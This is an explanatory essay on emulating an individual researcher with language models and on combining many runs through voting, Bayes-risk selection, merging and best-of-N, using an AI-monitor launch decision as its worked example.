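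The correlations, however, rise with each addition of personal information, so the answers do reflect some of it. Peng and colleagues explain how correlations can rise without accuracy improving. For example, two people with the same demographics might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. An emulation based on demographics gives 3 for both. The twins might give 3 and 5, which are also one point off each time, but in the right order.

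An emulation may therefore be more useful for comparing people than for stating one person's view. The group could ask whether Brandt's emulation gives the monitor a lower chance of catching an evasive model than her colleagues' emulations do, and put less weight on the exact probability. Averaging runs should help a little with such comparisons, because random variation between runs makes it harder to see how people rank. In the digital-twin study, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0, which removes most of that variation, raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232, but accuracy rose only from 0.748 to 0.752.

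These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose emulations got twice as many distinctive questions right when they had an interview and survey answers. Part of the difference may be that Park's richest emulations were given the person's other answers to the same surveys and experiments, while Peng's twins had to extrapolate to unfamiliar studies.

The executives' forecasts suggest the same explanation. When the prompt included an executive's own past answers to the same question, the spread of the emulated answers rose from 26% to 90% of the real spread. Graham and colleagues found that the forecasts still tracked the executives' current answers after controlling for the previous one, which suggests that the model wasn't simply copying it. Brandt's verdicts on earlier monitors may therefore be more useful in the starting prompt than a long account of her career. Length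 by itself seems to matter little, since a 13,000-character summary of the 500 answers worked about as well as the full set.

The two studies of people also measured correlation differently. Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng calculated it across people for each question. Park's correlation was much higher. With a single researcher, only the correlation across questions can be calculated. It can look high even if the model has no information about Brandt, because the model's default answers already reflect which proposals most researchers like.

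### Emulated scholars

Studies of scholars have had similar results about which information helps. Gu and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with three other models, and also tested each model with the researcher's papers on the test topic. The table shows how closely the models matched the researcher's real reasoning, as scored by an automatic judge.

| Model | No papers | Another researcher's papers | Own papers on earlier topics | Own papers on the same topic |
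|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.44 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 3.59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.72 |

The pattern seen in GPT-5.1 held in all four models. They scored 0.13 to 0.19 points higher with a researcher's own earlier papers than with another researcher's, but no higher than with no papers. On this measure, the whole advantage of the right papers came from the wrong papers lowering scores. A comparison between two researchers therefore needs a third condition with no researcher.

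Emulations outperformed those given no papers only when they were given papers on the same topic. Some of that gain may come from copying, since consecutive papers on one topic share problems and methods. Copying Brandt's method from a closely related paper could still help a group consulting her about a monitor, as long as the new case is similar.

The judge also rated whether the output avoided approaches the researcher had criticised in the past, which is much of what people want from a sceptic. All four models scored higher with the researcher's own earlier papers than with no papers, which is a hint of a more personal signal, though the gains were only 0.02 to 0.21 points. The judge presumably worked from the same papers the model had just read, so repeating a criticism may raise the score more than applying it to a new case.

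*MirrorMind* reports a test on a more concrete task. For each of 200 scientists from many fields, the model received some of the scientist's recent papers and had to pick which of ten summarized papers the scientist wrote next. With MirrorMind's memory of the scientist's work, the small models Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 49% and 52% of the time. Without it they were correct 37% and 42% of the time, about four times the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the recent papers narrow down the topic.

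The memory thus adds 10 to 12 points that are specific to the author. Part of this gain comes from ordinary retrieval, because rival memory systems with no model of the author's style reached 47% to 48% at best. Predicting the subject of someone's next paper is also easier than predicting their judgement. Brandt's next paper will very probably be about supervising AI systems, but knowing that is little help in predicting whether she would approve this monitor.

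We can't tell from a score near 50% whether voting would help, either, because it could be the average of questions the model always gets right and others it always gets wrong. The near-unanimous errors in the voter study make that likely, but someone would have to repeat the runs to find out.

### A default that many models share

Using models from several companies may not avoid the default answer. *Artificial Hivemind*, published in October 2025, reported that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, their answers fell into just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. The paper presented this as an example of language models' general tendency to give similar answers to open questions.

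Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed the description. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. Some answers offered several metaphors. In 2,150 answers from the original project, rivers accounted for 90.2% and weaving for 3.3%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

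Schaeffer and colleagues also found the general claim overstated. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. But when Schaeffer's group compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still exceeded 0.8, because answering the same question makes texts similar even when their content differs. Some convergence remains after this correction, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither paper measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

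The models in both papers were not imitating anyone, so these are their default answers. Voting works no better when one answer dominates a long tail of others than when the answers form two clusters. If Brandt would compare time to a glacier, a vote will still choose the river, because the glacier appears in about 3% of the newer models' answers. This holds whether the runs come from one model or from fifteen.

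The tail matters for other remedies because it shows that models can produce the rarer answers without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Adding a description of Brandt also changes the prompt, but variety alone doesn't bring the answers closer to hers.

### Tracing an agreement to its source

None of these studies ran an emulation of one named researcher many times and compared the vote with that researcher's own answers, and no such test seems to exist yet. The closest are the study of executives, which emulated named individuals, and Gu's study, which emulated scholars. A group that relies on Brandt's emulation therefore has to check for itself whether the runs are agreeing on Brandt's own views or on something else.

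The group can do this by changing the prompt and repeating the runs, much as the studies above did. Suppose it asks three yes-or-no questions about the monitor, and 14 of Brandt's 16 runs answer no to each. It then makes 16 runs with no persona, 16 with a colleague's papers in place of hers, and 16 with her usual prompt minus the sentence about reassuring test results. The counts below are invented.

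| Runs answering no, out of 16 | Should the company launch today? | Should it rely on the monitor alone? | Is the false-alarm audit convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's prompt | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| No persona | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| A colleague's papers | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Brandt's prompt without the sentence | 14 | 12 | 5 |

The model's answer to launching today is no whoever it emulates, so the 14 votes add almost nothing to the default answer. The colleague's emulation gives the same answer as Brandt's on whether to rely on the monitor alone, which suggests that the runs reflect how the model portrays people in her field. Only the verdict on the audit is specific to Brandt's prompt, and it depends mostly on one sentence. The group should check that sentence against her papers, because an exaggeration would produce the same lopsided vote as an accurate description.

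The group can't tell from the counts whether Brandt would say no. She may well agree with the default about launching today, and she may have found this audit convincing. From the comparison, the group can see that the answer about the audit is the one of the three that most needs checking with her, because neither the default nor her colleague supports the emulation there.

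## Combining written answers and positions with several parts

Counting fourteen noes out of sixteen is easy when a question allows only yes or no. But when Brandt's emulation is asked for its opinion of a research plan, it writes several paragraphs, and sixteen runs produce sixteen different texts, so a vote over exact wording would end in a tie. Several rules can combine the texts into one answer, but they don't all give the same answer.

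### Seven short judgements

Suppose the company asks seven fresh runs whether to launch its new assistant with the monitor as the main safeguard.

| Run | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Don't launch yet. First test the monitor on a model trained to hide its reasoning. |
| 2 | Not yet. Until someone has trained a model to evade the monitor, its score means little. |
| 3 | Launch in stages, starting with 5% of customers. |
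| 4 | Launch in stages, and audit the false alarms every month. |
| 5 | Launch in stages, and pause if the alarm rate changes. |
| 6 | Let staff use it now, and run the evasion test before any customer does. |
| 7 | Don't launch. You tuned the monitor on the model it supervises, so its score tells you nothing about other models. |

Only run 7 noticed the tuning, but that is what the real Brandt would point out after an afternoon with the logs.

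### Counting verdicts or groups

The simplest method is to have every run end with a verdict from a fixed list, and then take a vote. If the question is whether customers should get the assistant now, runs 1, 2, 6 and 7 answer no, and no wins by four to three. If the question is whether the company should start using the assistant in any form, run 6 answers yes instead, and yes wins by four to three. The group should therefore settle the question's wording before it sees any answers.

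Each run should also state its own verdict, because extracting verdicts from prose afterwards can distort the results. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) had a small model answer competition mathematics problems after reading either four earlier solutions or only their final answers. When at least two of the four were right, reading the full solutions seemed to raise accuracy by 16 percentage points if the first answer in each response was scored. Scoring the last answer reduced the benefit to less than one point.

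Another rule groups the answers by meaning and takes the largest group. Computer programs are easy to group because those that produce the same output belong together. With prose, someone must decide how fine the groups should be. The staged rollout wins with three of seven runs if answers are grouped by recommendation, but waiting wins with four if they are grouped by whether customers should wait. If the result depends on the grouping, the combined answer should include both counts.

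### Keeping the most typical answer

Minimum Bayes risk, a rule from decision theory, needs no groups. It scores how similar each answer is to every other and keeps the one with the highest average:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}u(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $u$ is a similarity score, usually from a program that compares the meaning of two texts. Suppose two answers that make the same recommendation score 0.8, and the evasion-test answers (runs 1 and 2) score 0.2 against the staged-rollout answers (runs 3 to 5). Run 6 has something in common with both groups and scores 0.6 against each of those five answers. Run 7 scores 0.3 against runs 1 and 2, 0.1 against runs 3 to 5, and 0.2 against run 6.

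| Answer | Average similarity to the other six |
|---|---|
| Runs 1 and 2 (evasion test first) | 0.38 |
| Runs 3 to 5 (staged rollout) | 0.45 |
| Run 6 (staff only until the test) | 0.53 |
| Run 7 (tuned on the same model) | 0.18 |

Run 6 wins although no other run made its recommendation. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) give a similar example in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. A customer-service model had to reply with either repair steps for a router or a draft email asking for a replacement, and the rule chose a reply that mixed the two. They also built 3,000 sets of answers that differed in kind, such as a sentence, a list or a table. With two common similarity measures, the rule chose the most typical answer of a given kind in only 36% and 48% of cases. Their remedies include clustering the answers first. In Brandt's case, that would replace the compromise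 with a staged rollout, which is no closer to her position.

The same idea works for numbers, where the result depends on how distance is measured. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that minimising the total absolute distance to all the answers gives the median, and minimising the total squared distance gives the average. The average may be a number that no run gave. With raw text, the rule can only pick an existing answer, because nobody has a practical way to compute the best possible text. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this limit by converting answers into a structured form in which a program can compute the best one.

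Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put eight sampled answers into one prompt and asked the model which was most consistent with the rest. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% this way, against 90.4% with an ordinary vote and 82.9% for an answer picked at random. On TruthfulQA, where the answers are free text and can't be put to an ordinary vote, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.9% to 67.7%. With 16 answers in the prompt, however, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and the model's choice matched the ordinary vote less often. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble with long prompts and with counting.

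If no two lists are identical, the model could pick the one whose items appear most often in the others. Run 6 would do well again by this measure, because it shares the limited start with three other runs and the evasion test with two.

Later methods need less computation or are more accurate, but they also favour typical answers. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) compares answers using learned summaries inside the model, which adds at most 0.9% to the running time. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program to rank answers by five features, including how often an answer occurs and how far its meaning lies from the centre of all the answers. On factual questions about people and things, this ranker did better with 18 samples than ordinary voting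 with 99.

Marina and colleagues expect atypical answers to be less reliable, which is sensible for facts. But a group that consults a sceptic often wants the atypical answer. A ranker would give run 7 a lower score unless the group trained the ranker on Brandt's own answers.

### Writing a merged answer

A model can also read all the answers and write a new one. From the seven judgements it might produce: "Launch in stages, starting with 5% of customers, and use the first stage to test the monitor on a model trained to hide its reasoning." Both parts come from the runs, but no run recommended this combination. Runs 1, 2 and 6 recommended doing the test before any customer used the assistant, and runs 3 to 5 didn't recommend it at all. The new answer looks like a consensus, but it conflicts with every run that recommended the test.

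A merged answer may differ from all the runs, which can be an advantage in mathematics. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute as Teacher* that merged answers differed from the majority answer on 5% to 15% of questions and were sometimes right when every run was wrong. But a model that gets a problem right after reading wrong solutions may have just solved it from scratch. Farmanfarmaian therefore compared merging with a fresh attempt in which the same model saw only the problem.

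| Correct solutions among the four | Fresh attempt | Merged answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 15.5% | 0% |
| One | 43.0% | 67.2% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 59.7% | 88.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, reading them made the model less accurate than starting again. When at least two were right, merging beat a fresh attempt, but voting did at least as well at no extra cost. (The gain over a fresh attempt with one correct solution wasn't statistically significant, and the study used one small model on 60 problems.)

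When only one solution was correct, merging did far better than voting. *PoTRE* (2026) reports a similar result for a system in which one model combines the answers of several agents. When a correct answer had lost the vote, the combining model recovered it in 22% to 41% of cases. These results probably don't carry over to Brandt, because a model can recognise a lone correct answer by checking the mathematics. Checking run 7's reasoning could show that its point is sound, but not that Brandt would make it.

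Research reports are closer to what a group would ask of an emulated researcher. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer 100 research questions, and had Grok 4.6 merge the three answers to each. A judge model checked every individual and merged answer against a list of points a good answer should contain.

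| Answers that contained the point | Kept by direct merging | Kept when an analyst worked first |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Two | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| One | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| None | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The analyst was a separate call to Grok that listed the claims, agreements and disagreements before another call wrote the final text. About half of the points that appeared in only one answer were still lost. The analyst's notes averaged 7,150 words, longer than the final answers, but a reader could use them to find where a point had been lost. In one case, two of the three answers largely ranked the insurers in the question. The analyst ruled out ranking them without comparing policy wording, and the final text gave conditional advice instead.

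Merging instructions often encourage this kind of softening, which would hurt an emulated sceptic. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) prompts the model to omit a claim or mark it as uncertain when the answers disagree and don't settle the matter. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) proposes merging the segments on which several samples agree, which would also leave out a point made by only one run.

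The evidence on quality is mixed. Wu and colleagues' merged reports scored about the same as Claude's alone and better than the other two models'. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) found that text merged from different models lost to a single model's answer more than 80% of the time. Having a judge choose one whole answer did well. Independent judges confirmed the direction of these results but found much smaller differences. Neither study measured fidelity to a person.

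| Rule | Result for the seven judgements | What happens to run 7's point |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on "customers now?" | No, by four to three | Its vote counts, but the reason is lost |
| Verdict on "any use now?" | Yes, by four to three | The majority outvotes it |
| Largest group by recommendation | Staged rollout | It is a group of one and loses |
| Minimum Bayes risk | Run 6 | It ranks last |
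| Model names the most consistent | Probably run 6 or a staged rollout | The model is unlikely to choose it |
| Merged text | Staged rollout with a test in the first stage | It disappears or becomes a general caution |

None of the rules in the table produces the answer Brandt would give. A group that needs a single document can still merge the answers, but it should have the writer note which runs made each recommendation. Readers can then spot any recommendation that no run made, such as testing during the first stage.

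### When majorities contradict each other

Many research judgements have parts that depend on one another. Suppose the group asks three runs whether to work on a new method for detecting hidden reasoning. All three accept that the project is worth doing only if the method scales to large models and the result would matter.

| | The method scales | The result would matter | Work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
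| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each run is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first described this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive dilemma and prove that switching from majority voting to another rule of the same general kind doesn't solve it.

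Their theorem applies to two or more judges who consider at least two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. It places three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: it accepts every possible combination of individual positions, provided that each position is rational.
- Anonymity: it gives the same result whichever judge holds which position.
- Systematicity: its judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

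The combined position must also be complete (for each statement, it accepts either the statement or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No rule can meet all these requirements.

The three runs above are enough to prove the result for three judges. Two runs accept "it scales", two accept "it would matter", and two deny that both are true. By anonymity and systematicity, the rule must accept all three of these statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both are true, which implies "it scales", a statement the rule did not accept. For larger odd numbers, List and Pettit add judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. For even numbers, they use a case where half the judges accept that both are true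 and half deny it, so the rule must accept both that claim and its denial, or neither.

The problem also affects numerical estimates. Suppose three runs each estimate the chance that the method scales and the chance that the result would matter if it does. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both hold.

| | It scales | It matters if it scales | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 90% | 30% | 27% |
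| Run 2 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Run 3 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Median | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Multiplying the combined estimates gives 36%, which matches neither the median nor the average in the last column. Dietrich and List prove a more general impossibility theorem that covers cases like this. The theorem again assumes that the combined judgement on each issue depends only on the individual judgements on that issue. This requirement is useful in a committee partly because it makes strategic voting harder, since nobody can shift the result on one issue by misreporting their view on another. Separate runs of Brandt's emulation have no reason to vote strategically, so the group can drop this requirement more easily than a committee can.

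### Premises, conclusions or a whole position

Voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them keeps the combined position consistent. Voting only on the conclusion also avoids the contradiction, but *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that it leaves the combined position incomplete. The group would learn that Brandt's emulation opposes the project, but not why.

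Which vote comes closer to Brandt's view depends on where the runs make errors. The table shows the chance that each vote reaches her conclusion with fifteen runs, assuming that errors on the two premises are independent.

| Brandt's view and the runs' fidelity | One run | Vote on the conclusion | Vote on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts both premises, and runs match her 70% of the time on each | 49% | 47% | 90% |
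| She accepts that it scales (runs match 80%) but denies that it would matter (runs match 40%) | 52% | 56% | 22% |

In the first case, a run has to get both premises right to reach her conclusion, so small errors add up, and voting on each premise removes them. In the second case, her view that the result wouldn't matter is distinctive, so voting on each premise replaces it with the default view and leads to a recommendation in favor of the project. Voting on the conclusion does better, but partly by luck, because nearly four in ten of the runs that reach her conclusion do so for reasons she doesn't share.

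The group can also choose the complete set of judgements that occurs most often, so that the conclusion comes with reasons that support it. That conclusion isn't necessarily closer to Brandt's. In both rows of the table, accepting both premises is the most common position (49% and 48% of runs), so with enough runs this method gives the same conclusions as the premise vote. In the original example with three runs, every position occurs once, so none can be chosen this way.

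Giarimpampa and colleagues faced a similar choice when their emulated security experts could select several options. Their main analysis used the exact set of options that occurred most often in ten runs, and they checked it against a rule that kept every option chosen by at least half the runs. This second rule can break a limit that every run respected. Suppose the company has time for only two checks. Four runs pick the evasion test and the audit, three pick the audit and the transfer test, and three pick the evasion test and the transfer test. Each check gets at least six of the ten votes, so the rule recommends all three.

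List and Pettit describe two other ways to avoid contradictions. The first works when an odd number of runs can be ordered so that, for every statement, the runs that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. The middle run then agrees with the majority on every statement, so the group can adopt that run's whole position. The second is to require more than a simple majority. With three connected statements, accepting only those that more than two thirds of the runs accept rules out a contradiction. Fewer than a third of the runs reject each accepted statement, so if all three are accepted, at least one run must accept all of them. With sixteen runs, the threshold is eleven. Statements that fall short stay open, which is often the most accurate result to report.

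A contradiction can also be a sign that the runs don't match Brandt well. Dietrich and List show that if independent judges are each more likely than not to be right on every part, contradictions become rarer as judges are added, because the truth is consistent. The same holds if "right" means matching Brandt, provided her own position is consistent. If fifty runs still contradict themselves as a group, they probably match her no more than half the time on at least one part.

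### Reporting the split

For many purposes, the group doesn't have to choose one answer. It could report all seven judgements: "Three runs would launch in stages. Two would first run an evasion test, and one would limit use to staff until that test is done. One would not launch, because we tuned the monitor on the model it supervises." Somebody can check the last claim in the company's records. If it is true, it matters even though only one run mentioned it.

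It also helps to ask each run which of the other options it could accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had three people in Malaysia judge whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable and give a short reason each time. On 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers had majority support, so naming a single winner would have hidden another answer that most people accepted. But people accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced at least two such answers on about 80% of questions. The written explanations are better evidence that people had good reasons for accepting different answers, and an emulated researcher's explanations are useful in the same way.

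When the options are fixed, each run can give a probability for every option. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had 30 emulated respondents for each demographic group answer survey questions this way. They averaged the probabilities, so an option that few respondents favoured kept its share of the probability.

A split between runs doesn't necessarily mean Brandt would be uncertain. As Jayalath and colleagues explain, runs differ where the model is unsure, and a model can be unsure about something she settled years ago. The model can also be sure where she wavers. Park's emulations, for example, repeated their survey answers more often than the people they emulated did.

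The group can use the 250 questions she answered twice to test whether splits carry any information about her. Suppose it calls a question split when at least four of sixteen runs disagree with the most common answer, and finds the following (invented) counts.

| | Runs split | Runs mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt changed her answer | 30 | 20 |
| Brandt repeated her answer | 40 | 160 |

She changed her answer on 43% of the split questions and on 11% of the others, so here a split would be evidence that she might go either way. If the runs had split on 10 of the 50 questions where she changed her answer and on 40 of the other 200, the rate would be 20% in both rows. A split would then be no evidence of her uncertainty, and the group should treat it as sampling noise.

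Without such data, the runs' reasons give some clues. If the runs disagree about a fact that the brief left out, adding the fact should end the split. Brandt's own uncertainty is a more plausible explanation when both sides rely on concerns from her papers and several runs call the decision close. If the runs give the same reasons but reach opposite verdicts, and a small change of wording reverses the tally, the group should report that the emulation has no stable answer, not that Brandt is undecided.

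## Picking one run instead of voting

Of the seven runs that judged whether to launch the assistant, only run 7 raised the objection the real Brandt would raise, that the company had tuned the monitor on the model it supervises. Votes, groupings and merged texts all lost that reason. Selection could keep it. The group makes N runs, gives each one a score and keeps the run with the highest score, a method that engineers call best-of-N. The output is one whole run, so the recommendation comes with its own reasons, and a view that appears in a single run can win. (Rules that keep the most typical answer also return a whole run, but they ranked run 7 last.)

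When one run is picked, the result depends on the scorer. If the scorer ranks a bad run first, that run is used even if most of the others are good, whereas in a vote the good runs can outnumber the bad ones.

### What sixteen runs are likely to contain

If a single run gives some answer with probability $p$, then $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one contains it is

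$$1-(1-p)^N\le Np$$

If one run in seven raises the tuning objection, a group of sixteen runs has a 92% chance of including it. If an answer appears in only one run in a hundred, sixteen runs have a 15% chance of including it, and an even chance requires 69 runs.

In the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, raters found that a researcher's thinking had transferred in 2% of GPT-5.1's outputs. If every question had that 2% chance, at least one of sixteen runs would succeed 28% of the time. But the raters saw only one output per researcher, so the model may instead always emulate 2% of researchers well and never the rest, in which case extra runs would not help.

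The limit of $Np$ holds for any scorer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that selection returns a particular output, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let $A$ be the chance that a run scores no higher than this output, and $B$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. All $N$ runs score no higher with probability $A^N$, and all score strictly lower with probability $B^N$, so selection returns the output with probability $A^N-B^N$. Since $A-B=p$, the chance that one run produces the output, this is at most $Np$. Selecting from sixteen runs therefore makes no output more than sixteen times as likely as it is in one run.

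### How far the pick can move

Beirami and colleagues also limit the overall change. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that one run produces output $y$, and $\pi_N(y)$ for the probability that selection returns it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_N(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)}\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

At $N=16$ the right-hand side is about 1.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). This means that the outputs selection returns are, on average, roughly six times as likely as they would be from a single run. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is close to the true value for essays, which almost never repeat word for word, but far too high for questions with few possible answers. If a run says yes or no with equal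 probability, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, whereas the formula keeps growing with $N$.

Developers who use selection to improve a chatbot value this limit because it keeps most of the chatbot's existing abilities intact. For an emulated researcher, it limits how far the pick can depart from the emulation. Brandt herself does not appear in the formula. Suppose 30% of runs give her answer to a distinctive question and the rest give the default. With sixteen runs, a scorer that always recognises her answer returns it 99.7% of the time, and a scorer that always favours the default almost never returns it. These results diverge from the emulation by about 1.2 and 0.4 nats, both within the limit.

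### How good the scorer has to be

Suppose the scorer compares a run that matches Brandt with one that doesn't, and ranks the matching run higher with probability $a$. In a simple model of such a scorer, if $m$ of the $N$ runs match her, the pick matches her with probability

$$\frac{mk}{mk+N-m},\qquad k=\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The table applies this to the invented test set used for voting. In that set, a single run matches Brandt 80% of the time on questions where she agrees with the default and 30% of the time on distinctive questions.

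| Method, with sixteen runs | Brandt agrees with the default (60% of questions) | Distinctive questions (40%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at random | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Majority vote | 99.6% | 5.0% | 61.7% |
| Selection, scorer right in 70% of pairs | 90.0% | 48.5% | 73.4% |
| Selection, scorer right in 90% of pairs | 97.1% | 76.5% | 88.9% |
| Selection, scorer ranks the default higher in 70% of pairs | 90.0% | 16.1% | 60.4% |

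Even a mediocre scorer does much better than the vote on distinctive questions, because it can pick Brandt's answer even when only a minority of runs give it. The vote is still better on questions where Brandt agrees with the default. On those questions, the scorer that favours the default does exactly as well as the one that recognises Brandt's answer in 70% of pairs, so the group can tell the two scorers apart only by testing on distinctive questions.

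### People who know the original

Brandt's colleagues are natural candidates to pick the run. The best-known test of such experts is *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote short answers to ten questions, and the model answered each question four times. The researchers discarded answers that were too short, one that discussed Dennett in the third person and one that might have offended readers, but they did not select answers for quality.

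Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer out of the five. They were right 51% of the time. Chance would give 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. The experts' best results, 80% and 76%, came on questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used surnames. On the other eight questions the experts were right 44% of the time.

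On two of the ten questions, more experts chose a machine answer than chose Dennett's. Asked whether a robot could have beliefs, Dennett replied that the best way to make one is still to have a baby, and five experts picked that answer. Eleven picked a machine answer that attributed beliefs to some existing robots, and eight picked another machine answer. On the free will question, eight experts picked Dennett's answer and eleven picked a machine answer that began by distinguishing kinds of freedom, as philosophers who share his view commonly do.

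In both cases, the experts may have preferred an answer typical of Dennett to the one he actually wrote. His answer about robots seemed to conflict with his early work, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence to it. Preferring typical answers is acceptable if the group wants Brandt's most frequent answer, but it would count against a run that correctly predicted an unusual reaction.

The experts were more useful for rejecting answers. There were nine machine answers out of forty that no expert chose, and the experts rated those nine 1.68 on average on a five-point scale of likeness to Dennett. They rated one answer about consciousness 1.20, while people recruited online gave it 3.59 for how much it sounded like a real philosopher. So it takes someone familiar with the original person to catch a plausible answer that the person would never give.

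People who know someone well don't necessarily pay attention to that person's opinions. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), thirty people played a game in which one player chatted with two friends, one of whom was imitating the other, and had to guess which was the imitator. Guessers explained their guesses mainly by word choice, spelling habits and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely by values. The topics, such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, gave players little chance to show their values. Players who guessed wrong were 72% confident on average.

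The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to build an imitation of the lead author from ten years of his messages. Twenty friends chatted with both him and the imitation, and 13 identified the author, a result statistically indistinguishable from guessing. One friend suspected a player who had ignored an insult, because the author "would've pushed back". For a sceptic like Brandt, that kind of evidence matters far more than spelling. A group using her colleagues as scorers should therefore show them a plain summary of each run's verdict and reasons, and ask whether she would defend that position.

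The emulation that best matches a person's style can also differ from the one that best matches their opinions. *Individual Turing Test* (Wellyanto et al., 2026) asked seven acquaintances of one person to rank real and simulated replies. Further training on the person's messages captured chat style better, while looking up relevant old messages worked better for opinions and preferences.

### How likeness rewards caricature

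Scoring likeness automatically costs less than hiring experts to judge it. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) used a program that converts writing style into numbers, so that two texts by one person usually lie close together. They gave six models sample reviews by 100 Amazon customers and asked for reviews of other kinds of product in the same style. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews came close enough to pass as the same author's 32.5% of the time, and no other model exceeded 2.5%.

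Gemini had achieved this largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples, and with the other, which forbade copying, they still contained 690. Two sets of reviews by the same customers had only 58 exact matches. If the group selected Brandt's runs by this kind of score, it would favour runs that quote her over runs that apply her thinking to the monitor.

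Copying does not explain the success of the Dennett model. In *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words*, Schwitzgebel (2022) answers the objection that the experts had recognised old text by Dennett. The machine answers shared only 21 strings of six or more words with the training texts, mostly book titles and stock phrases. But they reused his phrasing more than he did, with 38 different five-word strings from his earlier work per 1,000 words, compared with 24 in his own new answers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the model may in some respects be a "supernormal" Dennett.

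Selection can produce such a caricature even when every run is faithful. Suppose Brandt uses two of her favourite expressions per page, and the runs also average two, with a standard deviation of one. Of sixteen runs, the one with the most will have nearly four. The same can happen to her judgement. If she and each run reject 60% of proposals, at least one of the sixteen runs will almost always reject. A scorer that treats rejection as typical of Brandt will pick such a run, so she will seem to oppose almost everything.

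Wellyanto's imitation overdid the author's style even without any selection. Friends noticed too many emojis and the same greeting three times. *Back in Style* (2026) describes a chatty simulated customer who became a rambling storyteller, and warns that following a style specification faithfully doesn't make the result natural.

A better score would reward runs that use favourite expressions about as often as Brandt does, so that a run with four scores lower than a run with two. It also helps to measure exaggeration separately, as in CoMPosT, a test that *Shachi* (2025) reproduces. CoMPosT has one score for whether a persona is distinguishable from the default and another for how much the simulation amplifies features associated with the persona and topic. A good run of Brandt's emulation should score high on the first and low on the second.

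### Model judges and tests of correctness

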